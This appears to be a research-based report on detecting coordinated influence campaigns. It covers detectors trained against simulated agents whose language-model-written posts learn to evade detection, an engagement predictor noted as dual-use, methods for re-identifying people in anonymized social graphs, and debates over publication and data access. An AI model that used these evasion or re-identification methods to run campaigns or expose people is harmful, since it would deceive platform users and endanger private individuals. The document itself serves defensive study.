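Existing kinds of detectors mostly learned patterns specific to one operator, so they did badly on other operators even before anyone adapted to them. Models that used the text of posts, the way posts spread or both had an F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 when the training and test accounts belonged to the same operator, but 0.52 to 0.55 when the test accounts belonged to another operator. The test sets held equal numbers of operator and genuine accounts, so guessing would score about 0.5.

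Tian and Rizoiu then trained software agents to imitate the accounts in the archive. Each agent chooses its next action based on its history, and a language model writes the post. The detector reads the history one post at a time and decides whether to flag the account, clear it or keep watching. The agents and the detector take turns training, each adjusting to the other's latest version.

The researchers ran ten such contests. The agents adapted in nine of them, which differed in how the agents started and whether they sought to avoid detection, attract engagement or do both. In the tenth, a control, only the detector learned. The researchers then measured how often each agent got past the detectors from all ten contests, and trained a final detector on the agents in order from easiest to hardest.

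The table gives the macro F1 of that detector and four others. "Static training" refers to a detector of the same general design trained only on the twelve archived campaigns. The last column gives the range across three groups of adaptive agents.

| Detector | Known campaigns, new accounts | Unseen operator | Unseen operator, later period | Adaptive agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of posts only | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.26–0.59 |
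| Combined coordination network from *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.54–0.73 |
| IOHunter, by Minici and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Static training | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.28–0.65 |
| Training against adaptive agents | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78–0.87 |

Adaptive training clearly improved the researchers' own detector, from 0.62 to 0.81 on ordinary campaigns from unseen operators. IOHunter, a good network detector trained without an adaptive opponent, did about as well on the same campaigns. It scored 0.79, and the 0.02 difference is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs. IOHunter also averaged 0.79 in its designers' own test on unseen countries, which makes the figure more believable, although both tests used Twitter data about state-backed campaigns.

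The gap is much wider against adaptive agents. Detectors missed 43% of them after static training and 15% after adaptive training, and the false-positive rate fell from 12% to 10%. But only the final detector had trained against these agents, so a fairer comparison needs opponents that are new to all the detectors.

### Retesting after retraining

Tian and Rizoiu ran part of that comparison by freezing several of their detectors and training fresh agents against each one. Against the detector with static training, the share of missed accounts rose from 28–46%, depending on how the agents had started, to 52–81%. Against the detector with adaptive training, it rose from 12–16% to 18–23%.

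The advantage therefore held against new agents, but misses still rose by six to eight percentage points. The new agents had a fixed training budget, and an operator who trained agents for longer might increase misses further. The retest did not include IOHunter, so it remains unknown how well it would detect agents trained specifically to avoid it.

A detector trained against one kind of agent missed 31% of new agents of that kind and 64% of agents of another kind. A team that trains its detector against a single clever opponent may therefore produce one that mainly catches that opponent. Training on easy agents before hard ones gave the score of 0.81 on unseen operators, compared with 0.74 for a random order and 0.67 for the reverse order.

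Retraining can also make a detector worse at catching known campaigns. The detectors trained against one kind of agent scored 0.85 to 0.88 on those campaigns, compared with 0.90 for static training. Each retest should therefore include the old campaigns. It should also measure the false-positive rate again, because the old threshold may not suit the new scores.

Testing every new group of accounts takes time, so Tian and Rizoiu looked for a way to decide which to test first. They compared the posting habits of two groups without using any labels and found that a detector trained on one group tended to do worse on the other when their habits differed more. The rank correlation was moderate, at −0.58 across 18 pairs, and there was an important exception. Accounts run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, were the closest match to those of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian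 operator in the training data, yet the detector with static training still missed 58% of them. The measure can help a team decide which groups to test first, but groups that look similar to the training data still need testing.

### An engagement predictor with a second use

To train agents that seek attention, the researchers scored success with a model from their own earlier work, *DREAMS* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), which predicts how people will engage with misinformation. They had developed it on 2.37 million posts made on seven platforms from 2021 to 2025, to understand why people respond to false or misleading content. Its predictions were off by about 19% on average, and its source code is public. For the new study, they fitted the model to the Twitter training data and used its forecasts to teach agents which of several actions would draw the most reactions.

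This is clearly a dual-use case, even though the purpose was defensive. A spread forecast becomes a planning tool if users can score posts that do not exist yet, so anyone assessing one should check whether it allows this.

The agents trained only to seek engagement became easier to catch as training continued. An unchanged detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92, because they picked up behaviors that the detector had already learned from earlier campaigns. The predictor would have helped an operator who cares only about attention to get more of it, but it would also have made the operator's accounts easier to detect.

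Agents that had trained with the predictor before learning to avoid the detector kept their lead in predicted engagement afterwards, so detection does not automatically cancel a gain in reach. The engagement seekers were also easy to catch only because a detector checked for the right habits. On a platform without such a detector, they would have had the better engagement forecasts.

Tian and Rizoiu's paper has no section on ethics or limitations, and they do not say whether they will release the agents, the detector or the code. That omission matters most for the agents, because they have practised avoiding detection. The *TeleTwin* researchers, by comparison, did not release their campaign generator to the public but offer it to other researchers on request.

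The study has other limits. Its archive ends in February 2021, before operators had access to ChatGPT, and contains only campaigns that Twitter caught. The researchers kept only campaigns with mostly English posts, to suit their text generator. A language model wrote the agents' posts, and the agents could vary only a few aspects of their behaviour. They could not set up a front organisation or pitch an article to an editor, as the operators in OpenAI's October report did. No real people reacted to the posts, so "engagement" means the reactions that the model predicted. The results are good evidence that training against varied opponents helps, but much weaker evidence of how often a present-day operator would escape detection.

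### One operator account in a thousand

Adaptive training does not solve a problem that balanced test sets fail to show. Tian and Rizoiu also tested their detectors with the threshold set to give a 10% false-positive rate. Adaptive training raised the share of GRU accounts found from 42% to 73%, the largest gain in that test. The GRU file contains only 51 accounts, so chance alone could move the 73% by about ten points in either direction.

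Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to operators, and runs this detector on all of them. The number of correct flags is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.73 = 730,$$

and the number of wrong ones is

$$999{,}000 \times 0.10 = 99{,}900.$$

Only about one in 138 flags (0.7%) is correct. If an analyst needs five minutes for each flagged account, checking all 100,630 would take almost 8,400 hours, more than four years of full-time work. If the platform automatically suspended all flagged accounts, it would suspend nearly one in ten of its genuine users.

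Static training would have found 420 of the 1,000 operator accounts, so adaptive training catches 310 more, with the same 99,900 genuine users wrongly flagged. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to keep finding 73% of operator accounts while its false-positive rate fell from 10% to about 0.07%. It may not be able to, because a stricter threshold normally misses more operator accounts.

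The scoring rule used in training shows the same problem. The detector gained one point for each correct verdict, and lost one for a wrong flag and two for a missed operator. In the example, ignoring a small penalty for slow decisions, the detector would score 799,390 points, while one that never flagged anyone would score 997,000. Counting a miss as twice as bad as a false flag may be sensible when the two groups are equally large, but it favors flagging no one when operators are rare.

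Some researchers design detectors for rare operators from the start. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2026) assumes that operators are a very small fraction of users. Its method looks for accounts with unusual timing and language, needs no labelled examples, and beat competing methods on five datasets. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) looks for groups of accounts that have similar characteristics and push similar narratives.

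Smith and his co-authors tested their method on five operations from three countries, including conditions in which the operators made up a tiny share of accounts. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flags are correct as the threshold moves from strict to loose. It was 76 to 580 times that of a naive baseline and close to that of a method trained on labels. A large multiple may still mean a low score, since 76 times a baseline of 0.001 would be only 0.076 on a scale that ends at 1. But the area is the right quantity to measure, because it falls when wrong flags far outnumber correct ones.

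### Choosing among defences

Adversarial training, which means training against opponents like the simulated agents, has the best direct evidence of any defence against adaptation. It also takes a lot of work, because the team has to build convincing agents, run many contests and repeat the process as campaigns change. The team must also keep the resulting collection of agents secure. A small university team might reasonably spend its effort on held-out campaigns first, since IOHunter and the adaptively trained detector performed similarly on unseen operators.

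Combining several signals takes fewer resources, and evidence from real campaigns supports it. When Minici and colleagues removed the text from IOHunter, the average score across the six countries fell from 0.96 to 0.89. Removing the network instead lowered it to 0.87. The more useful signal varied by country. For China, the network alone scored 0.91 and the text alone 0.57, while for Iran the network scored 0.84 and the text 0.92. A team cannot know in advance which signal a new campaign will leave. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* also found that combining several behavioural traces improved results across campaigns, though not necessarily for each one.

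Placing the text and network descriptions side by side gave IOHunter an average of 0.89, no better than using the network alone. Its gain over the network alone came from a component that learns how much weight to give each description.

Independent signals can also cut false flags, which adversarial training in the base-rate example did not. Suppose the platform flags an account only if two detectors both flag it, each with the same 73% detection rate and 10% false-flag rate, and their errors are unrelated. It would then find 533 operator accounts and wrongly flag 9,990 genuine ones. With three detectors, it would find 389 and wrongly flag 999, so about 28% of flags would be correct, but it would miss most of the operator accounts.

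Real signals are rarely that independent. Genuine fans, for instance, may look suspicious in their wording, timing and hashtags. If the second detector also flagged half of the genuine accounts that the first flagged, 49,950 wrong flags would remain. The team should therefore measure how often its signals are wrong about the same people before relying on agreement between signals. Each additional signal also requires more data about users, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

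Provable robustness is a mathematical guarantee that limited changes to the graph will not alter the detector's classification. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) gave the first such guarantees for graph neural networks against changes to the links. It also introduced a training method that increased the number of nodes with a guarantee and improved accuracy. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) extended guarantees to any graph neural network.

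The 2020 method makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, classifies each one and uses the most common result. If the majority is large enough, changing fewer than a certain number of links provably cannot reverse that result. With 1,000 copies, each classification would take about 1,000 times as much computation.

There is little evidence for detectors of influence operations. The 2020 tests used standard benchmarks, such as networks of scientific citations, which contain no influence campaigns. Wei and colleagues cite work on whether graph-based detectors can be provably robust to tampered training data, so the idea is known in the field. But a guarantee about links does not cover changes to what accounts write, and Karn and Jensen found that detectors on the best-known false-news benchmark relied mostly on descriptions of posts and accounts. If a detector mistakes a protest group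 for a campaign, the guarantee also makes that mistake harder to correct.

Human review is the only one of these defences that can bring in facts from outside the data, such as whether an organisation exists or whether a group of activists planned its posts openly. *TeleTwin* advises against using any of its detectors without human review, and Wei and colleagues list human review that outsiders can audit among the field's main open problems. Neither paper measured how accurate reviewers are, or how often a flag leads them to see coordination where there is none.

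Reviewers also depend on what the detector sends them. In one of the harder *TeleTwin* tests, on average only one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign, even though the detector ranked a random campaign channel above a random genuine one 94% of the time. Some of the wrongly flagged channels in the simulated Telegram had repeated the campaign's claims after seeing them. A reviewer who looked only at how similar the posts were could easily punish people whom the campaign had misled.

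Human review works best after other checks have shortened the list. At five minutes per account, one analyst would need about three weeks to review the 1,388 accounts flagged by three fully independent detectors, compared with four years for those flagged by the single detector. The analyst would never see the 611 operator accounts on which the three detectors failed to agree, so the platform should also have reviewers examine a random sample of accounts below the threshold.

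## Deciding which code, models, data and findings to publish

Once the university team has tested its detector, it has to decide which parts to publish. It could, for instance, share the code without the data. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists outputs of AI research that researchers can release separately. A network detector has at least seven such outputs.

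| Item | What openness gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Others can criticise the approach, rebuild it and improve it | Skilled operators learn what kinds of evidence defenders use |
| Code | Others can find mistakes, and defenders save months of work | Operators and censors save the same work |
| Trained model | Auditors can try cases the team never considered, and defenders without labelled data get a working tool | An operator can check posts in private, and a censor can run the model on critics |
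| Thresholds | Readers can interpret the error rates | Anyone who also has the model can see which posts would pass |
| Account-level results | Outsiders can check individual verdicts | People face false accusations, harassment or manipulation |
| Training data | Others can check the labels and train better models | Anyone can search people's histories for a receptive audience |
| Weaknesses found in testing | Users learn when to distrust the detector | Operators can exploit a weakness until someone fixes it |

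The risk of publishing one item depends on what else is public. An operator of coordinated accounts can learn almost nothing from a threshold of 0.8 without the model that produces the scores. Similarly, replacing account names with random codes protects few people if the data include the full text of their posts, because anyone can search for a sentence and find who wrote it.

### The case for openness

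Outsiders often find problems that a detector's makers missed. The GossipCop collection was public, so Karn and Jensen could show that detectors made little use of its links. If it had been private, other researchers might still believe that the links explained the detectors' accuracy.

The people whose posts a detector judges also have an interest in how it works. Aïmeur and colleagues suggest publishing explanations or traceable justifications of verdicts so that the public can scrutinise them. They also warn that many studies take their labels from outside organisations whose methods may be opaque or biased. An auditor who had the code but didn't know where the labels came from could confirm the reported accuracy without noticing that the labels were unfair.

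Working tools matter most to defenders with little money, such as local newsrooms and small health agencies, which usually can't build their own detectors as a large platform can. Aïmeur and colleagues observe that most false-news models are never used outside the laboratory. Corsi and colleagues note that controlled release can slow beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

Secrecy may not protect a detector for long, because operators can see which of their accounts a platform suspends, and documents leak, as GoLaxy's did. Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even when everything except a key is public. A detector has no real key, but a platform can get some of the same benefit by publishing its method and keeping private its current thresholds and training data, which it can change if they leak.

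### The case for restraint

Operators of coordinated accounts can also read papers on how to detect them. In computer security, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the developer can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have adopted this conclusion, although it may not hold in their own field. In their framework, the effect of publication depends on whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard that defence would be to put in place everywhere.

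Weaknesses in social behaviour are much harder to fix than those in software, where a developer can write a patch once and send it to millions of computers. Suppose the university team finds that members of a patients' forum readily believe rumours about a particular vaccine. An operator could use the finding the same day, while doctors might need months to change the members' minds, if they could at all.

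A platform can fix a weakness in its detector by retraining the model, which is easier than changing a receptive audience. But fans and activists often behave much like a coordinated campaign, so the fix may lead the platform to flag more of them. Campaign operators with a copy of the detector can also test their posts against it in private, and Shevlane and Dafoe see reason not to give detectors away freely.

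For a network detector, the answers to these questions depend on what is being published. An operator with engineers can already learn the general method from published papers, so another description adds little. A finished list of influential accounts is riskier to publish, because amateurs could use it too and the people on it would have no simple way to protect themselves.

In later work on the same question, Corsi and colleagues argue that an AI system can favour attackers in one area and defenders in another. They also consider a release's effects on society as a whole, rather than on two opponents, because those effects are global. This is a difficulty for the university team because its code might help fact-checkers in a country with independent courts and censors in a country without them, and the team cannot publish it only in the first. Both frameworks are theoretical, so the team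 has to judge for itself how much weight to give each answer.

### Between full release and none

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss two cases from 2019 that show how options between full release and withholding work. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February but at first released only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students had built and released their own version. The developers of Grover, a model that could both write and detect false news, gave researchers its most powerful version on request.

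Releasing in stages is useful because a team can widen access later but cannot take back a published file. It only helps if the team learns something between stages, so the team should decide in advance what it will look for and what would make it stop. The students' replication of GPT-2 shows how soon others may copy a withheld model. A network detector might take longer to copy, since anyone rebuilding it would need labelled social data as well as computers.

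Delaying the release of a trained model makes it less useful to everyone. When Tian and Rizoiu left the year before the test out of the training data, the F1 of even their adaptively trained detector fell from 0.86 to 0.79, and the conventional detector's fell more. A model that a team holds back for a year would probably lose accuracy in a similar way. An operator would learn less from it about what platforms currently catch, but a newsroom would get a worse tool. Delay does little to reduce the risk from publishing a list of influential people, because many of them will still be influential a year later.

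A team can make a partial release by publishing its code with a small artificial dataset, so that others can run every step without seeing anyone's posts. They could find programming errors but couldn't confirm the accuracy figures. At least one independent group needs the real data or the trained model to do that.

Warning platforms before publishing is appropriate when a team finds a specific weakness that a platform can fix. The team tells the platform privately and sets a publication date, perhaps 90 days later. Without a date, a platform embarrassed by the problem could postpone the fix indefinitely. An early warning has little value if no platform uses a similar detector, or if the finding concerns people's beliefs.

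Release on request lets a team check who wants the model and why. But an applicant's university address is weak evidence of good intent, as GoLaxy's ties to a state research institute show, and a recipient can pass on a copy. The checks also take time, and a team that approves only famous institutions would exclude many of the poorer defenders it hoped to help. The team should publish its criteria and say how soon it will answer.

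### What conferences require

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics tells researchers to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. It also asks them to consider whether their work could help someone influence political processes. Researchers who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. But the code also asks researchers to provide enough information for outsiders to reproduce and audit their work.

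These demands can be reconciled fairly easily. *GRAPHREACT* (Yu, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the current NeurIPS checklist with its guidance. Authors must offer some reasonable way to verify their results, but for a new model this can be access for registered users. Reviewers cannot reject a paper merely because it comes without code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. The checklist therefore does not require a team to release a risky model to the public.

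NeurIPS reviewers can refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) does not publicly label these papers, and if one is accepted, its authors may choose whether to publish the ethics review. This protects authors from suspicion, but outsiders may never learn what worried the ethics reviewers.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences on language processing, has a similar checklist. Its questions cover potential risks, including disinformation and surveillance, and it lists release to approved users as one possible remedy. If a search can still identify people in a dataset, authors should discuss how someone could misuse the data. Authors may answer "No" to a question if they justify it, but papers that systematically lack answers or justifications face rejection without full review.

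Since 2025, the completed checklist has appeared with each accepted paper, so readers can see the answers too, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). ACL's *Ethical Review Recommendations* describe ethics review as more than box-ticking and say that ordinary reviewers can also reject a paper on ethical grounds.

ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media, requires authors to complete an ethics checklist. AAAI Press, which publishes its proceedings, does not count the checklist towards the page limit, so authors can answer at length. CySoc, a workshop on online threats that follows ICWSM's 2026 rules, also requires the checklist. Under the *Publication Ethics* rules of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify direct risks and should explain their decisions. The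 rules encourage measures to reduce the risks but do not require them.

### How well ethics statements identify misuse

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, and a year later it replaced this rule with the checklist. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out. The eleven papers on network analysis averaged 236 words. Most research on these statements measures their length and topics, which is only indirect evidence of whether they identify misuse, since a long statement can still miss the main risk.

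Ashurst and colleagues also found that words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. This is a crude measure, since a sentence denying any negative impact also contains the word "negative". Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements rather than counting words. Eighteen of them (6%) discussed effects on the media, mainly misinformation. Some statements described how a malicious person could use the work, while others listed only benefits or added a short caveat at the end.

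Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one statement that argued the work was unlikely to facilitate misuse because it improved existing capabilities without adding a radically new one. This claim about marginal risk may be right, but a reviewer would need a comparison with existing tools to judge it. Nanayakkara and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statement.

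Neither study can show how many risks the authors missed, because neither had an independent list of the risks in each paper. In a better test, outside experts would list plausible misuses for a sample of papers, and researchers would count how many of these the authors had named. If the experts listed five and two of those appeared in the paper's statement, the share would be 40%.

*Thorny Roses* (2023) surveyed language-processing researchers and found that they could name a range of possible harms from misuse of their work, but a large share had done nothing to prevent it. The paper proposes a checklist that covers possible misuse and steps to counter it.

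Stricter rules ensure that authors write something about ethics. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report that USENIX Security, a leading security conference, made ethics sections mandatory in 2025. It rejected more than 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. But several of the 20 researchers they interviewed warned that too much regulation encourages authors merely to comply, for example by having a language model write the section.

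*GRAPHREACT* presents a general method for reasoning over graphs. Its impact statement calls the potential risks "limited" and mentions wrong predictions and inherited biases, but not deliberate misuse. That may be acceptable for a general method, since NeurIPS does not expect researchers to trace every distant application of a generic algorithm. The same statement would be inadequate for the university team, whose model ranks real people by influence.

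*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) illustrates the difference with two statements about its own research. The ineffective one says that the researchers obtained the papers they studied legally. The effective one acknowledges that other researchers might treat its advice as a checklist, which would worsen the problem the study describes.

### The university team's decisions

If no platform uses the university team's detector yet and the reach test gave the results described earlier, the team might decide as follows.

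| Item | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Publish in full | Evidence that the description alone gives operators an important new ability |
| Code | Publish with artificial example data | A much larger gain in reach over public software |
| Trained model | Share on request with researchers and health agencies | Adoption by a platform, or a leaked copy |
| Thresholds | Publish those used in the tests | A platform or agency wants to use the same ones to make decisions |
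| Account-level results | Publish totals only | Independent proof that an operator controls a particular account |
| Training data | Publish a description and the sources of the labels, but no posts | Consent from the people concerned, or a secure way for others to analyse the data |
| Weaknesses | Publish wrongful flags in detail and missed campaigns in general terms | A platform has fixed the weakness, or operators already exploit it widely |

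The code is fairly safe to publish because the gain over public software was only 4.5%. If further tests showed a gain of 40%, the team could still publish the part that scores posts and withhold the part that ranks accounts, even though it wrote both for the same project.

The trained model is the hardest item to decide on. A wealthy state could build its own, but a ministry with fewer engineers could use the team's copy to search for critics. Auditors need the model to check whether it treats true reports fairly, and there are probably few enough of them that the team can handle requests individually. Before sharing the model with a health agency, the team must also check its data agreements. The ACL Rolling Review checklist says that derivatives of data obtained for research should not be used outside research contexts.

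If a platform adopted the detector, anyone with a copy could learn much more about what that platform catches, so the team should stop sharing the current version. If nobody has adopted it after a year and its accuracy has fallen, the team could consider publishing the old model so that others can replicate the results. The team would first have to check whether a censor could still use the model effectively.

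Publishing account-level results would harm many people even if the detector were fairly accurate. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of true posts. If its errors are independent, an honest account that shares 20 true posts has a

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

chance of at least one wrong flag. A public list of accounts that had posted "flagged content" would then include most active, honest users. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because the detector uses each account's past posts. The list might contain fewer honest people, but the detector would flag the same ones repeatedly, which would make them look guiltier.

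Some people on such a list would be victims of the campaign, like the misled channels in *TeleTwin*. In one set of simulations, a detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels in each run, including 11 misled ones, and publishing the names would have presented all 65 as suspects. But publishing accounts that investigators have tied to an operator can be valuable. Twitter's archive of such accounts made much of the research on detectors possible. A high score from the university team's model does not prove that an account is tied to an operator, and a high place in its influence ranking is not evidence of wrongdoing.

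The training data consist of a year of posts about health, some of which may reveal illnesses. Removing names would not be enough, since someone could search for the text of a post and find who wrote it. Removing the text as well would take out most of what the detector learned from. The team can still publish how it chose the posts, who labelled them and how often the labellers disagreed, which would let outsiders question the labels without access to the posts.

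The team should treat wrongful flags and missed campaigns differently when disclosing the detector's weaknesses. If the detector often flags true reports about hospital failures, the team should quickly publish the error rate and the kind of report affected, because reporters and patients need to know. Someone might use this information to get a true report flagged, but keeping it secret would leave reporters unable to contest a flag. The team can publish the share of campaigns the detector missed and the general circumstances, such as a new operator or a later period, and give the examples privately to platforms with similar detectors.

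### Signs of a bad decision

The clearest sign of a poor publication decision is withholding the method while publishing named accounts. Readers could then see which accounts the detector flagged but not why, and an operator could use the names without understanding the method. Releasing years of account histories while keeping the code secret for safety is a similar mistake, because skilled people can rewrite the code but account holders cannot undo the exposure of their data.

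Another warning sign is a team giving the same reason for every decision, even where it doesn't justify the decision, such as citing "open science" to publish a patient's posts or "security" to hide how often the detector flags true news. A team that cites security but withholds only unflattering results may be protecting its reputation. Reviewers can check by asking for the false-positive rate, which is of little use to someone running coordinated accounts if the team reports it without the model or examples.

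A decision that looks careful can also fail in practice. Offering material "on request" is of little use if nobody answers the requests, and a staged release only delays publication if the team has not decided what would stop the next stage. The team should name someone to review the decisions on a set date, and sooner if a platform adopts the detector.

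## Controlling access to social data and running detectors

The university team decided to share its trained model only on request and to keep its training posts private. It has to decide who gets access to the model and supervise how they use it. Large platforms face the same problem with far more data, and European Union law now sets out when they must give researchers access.

### Vetted access under the Digital Services Act

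The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules cover services that at least 10% of the EU population visits each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to that group in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from these services. Researchers apply directly to the platform for public posts, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A national regulator must first vet researchers who want data that the public cannot see.

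The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), usually called the delegated act, set out detailed rules for the second route in July 2025. Its examples of data that researchers can request include "relationship networks", records of what each user saw and reacted to, and information about moderation systems. Together, these data provide a social graph and a record of exposure, which outsiders normally cannot collect. They would be as useful to someone planning a rumour as to a defender studying how one spread.

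Each applicant must belong to a research organisation, declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project and promise to publish the results free of charge. Applicants must also disclose the project's funding, justify the data and period requested, and describe how they will protect the data. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. Those risks include harm to elections, public debate and public health, so a study of vaccine rumours in France could qualify, but a study of a campaign aimed only at Angolans would not clearly qualify.

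The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. This is usually Ireland, whose regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in late 2025, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and must give reasons if it needs longer. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request that specifies the data, the method of access and its start and end dates.

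The platform can ask the regulator to change the data request if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would create a significant vulnerability. Commercial concerns can justify tighter security, but they do not automatically justify a refusal. A platform that disagrees with the regulator's answer can propose mediation at its own expense, but the regulator does not have to take part.

Security requirements depend on how sensitive the data are. The regulator considers encryption, staff training, storage periods and plans for destroying the data. For the most sensitive data, it can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy. Its operator must give each researcher an individual identity, restrict them to the approved data and keep logs that let auditors trace who did what.

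The vetting is weaker at checking an applicant's intent. A regulator can check an employment contract, but the delegated act suggests a declaration as evidence of commercial independence, and a dishonest applicant could sign one. The funding disclosure gives the regulator something more concrete to investigate, and the regulator can take extra time if it sees a risk to the EU's security.

### How Article 40 works in late 2026

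In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria.

Some of the reasons for the rejection were substantial, since the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames or shown that it could meet the security requirements. But it also failed to prove its researchers' status, although they worked full time at universities, because the documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but they learned that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion and that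 Irish law governed the procedure.

Few researchers have applied for data access. In an Irish survey that Mason Hayes & Curran summarise, 103 researchers planned a total of 602 requests in the first year. After almost seven months, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, about 8% of that number, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Difficult paperwork may explain only part of the gap, because surveys of intentions usually overstate what people go on to do. Still, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers.

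The Commission enforces these duties against the platforms and has so far acted mainly on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in the first such decision under the DSA. European Interest's *Digital Services Act* reports that one reason was X's restriction of researchers' access to public data. The other reasons concerned its advertising archive and its misleading blue checkmarks. In theory, a fine can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

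X then promised to screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop using its terms of service to bar eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public posts automatically). The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) records that the EU's board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, partly because its audit measures were weak, but the Commission accepted it in July after clarifying several points. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so the plan is not yet evidence that access works.

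AliExpress has also made commitments to the Commission in this area. Meta's binding commitments of 30 November 2026 cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, not data access for researchers.

### Secure environments, Twitter's archive and data on request

A team that holds sensitive data can set up a secure research environment without waiting for a regulator. Researchers log in to the team's computers, analyze the data there and ask a reviewer to approve anything they want to take away. For the university team's health data, the reviewer could approve a table of totals and refuse a ranked list of accounts.

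The reviewer should also check totals, because comparing them can reveal what one person did. If one table shows that 50 members of a patients' forum shared 31 rumours, and another that 49 of the same members shared 25, a reader can work out that the remaining member shared six. A trained model is a harder case, because a researcher who takes it away can use it to score accounts elsewhere. The reviewer should therefore judge it by the same rules the team used when it decided not to publish its own model.

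Honest researchers lose some freedom in such an environment, since they depend on the holder's software and computing power. The delegated act limits this loss by requiring enough computing power for the project and by barring platforms from restricting standard tools without the regulator's approval. A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot easily check the work. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to stop researchers from sharing the data beyond their own team, and suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. One option is to give a reviewer a temporary login to the same environment.

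Anyone could download a version of Twitter's archive of state-backed operations. In this public version, Twitter hashed the names and identifiers of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, replacing each with a code that is always the same for the same input but is hard to reverse. Researchers could apply for a fuller version with the original identifiers.

This split gave many people enough data to train a detector, since the texts, times and types of posts remained. Tian and Rizoiu note that Twitter had linked 3,841 accounts to Russia's Internet Research Agency alone. The codes gave some protection to people whose accounts Twitter had included by mistake or an operator had taken over. However, researchers with only the coded version could not easily match a small account with records from other sites, which matters when a campaign runs on several platforms.

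An archive of this kind is also less sensitive than the university team's health data. Twitter had already attributed the archived accounts to operators and removed them, whereas most of the people in the health data have done nothing wrong.

Many academic teams send datasets to people who ask and sign an agreement. This is cheap and lets recipients use their own tools, but the team cannot see what they do with the data, and an agreement is hard to enforce in another country. Sharing copies this way suits data that would do limited harm if leaked. For account histories about health, a secure environment is worth the inconvenience.

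### Why removing names does not hide people in a graph

Even without names or the text of posts, a social graph can reveal who people are, because the pattern of someone's links is often unique. Imagine a graph of 10,000 accounts with coded names. A hospital, a patients' charity and a local newspaper each have 2% of these accounts as followers, and a stranger can work out which points they are from their size and position. The stranger also knows, from a doctor's public profile, that she follows all three. If people chose whom to follow independently, the expected number of other accounts that follow all three would be about

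$$10{,}000 \times 0.02^3 = 0.08.$$

The one matching account is then very probably hers. In reality, people who follow a hospital are more likely to follow a patients' charity, so perhaps 20 accounts would match. The stranger could still identify hers with a few more known links, and could then see which rumours she had shared and whom she had replied to, even if she had kept that activity private.

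Each person identified also makes it easier to identify the people around them. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed this in *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009) by comparing the links in an anonymous graph of Twitter with those in a graph of the photo-sharing site Flickr. They identified about a third of the people known to have accounts on both, with an error rate of 12%.

A team can blur the graph by deleting some links, adding false ones or rounding times to the nearest day, but this also removes details that a coordination detector needs. After rounding, two accounts that shared the same page ten seconds apart can look the same as two that shared it ten hours apart. A team that needs accurate links and times should therefore put the coded graph behind the same access controls as the original.

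### Controls on a running detector

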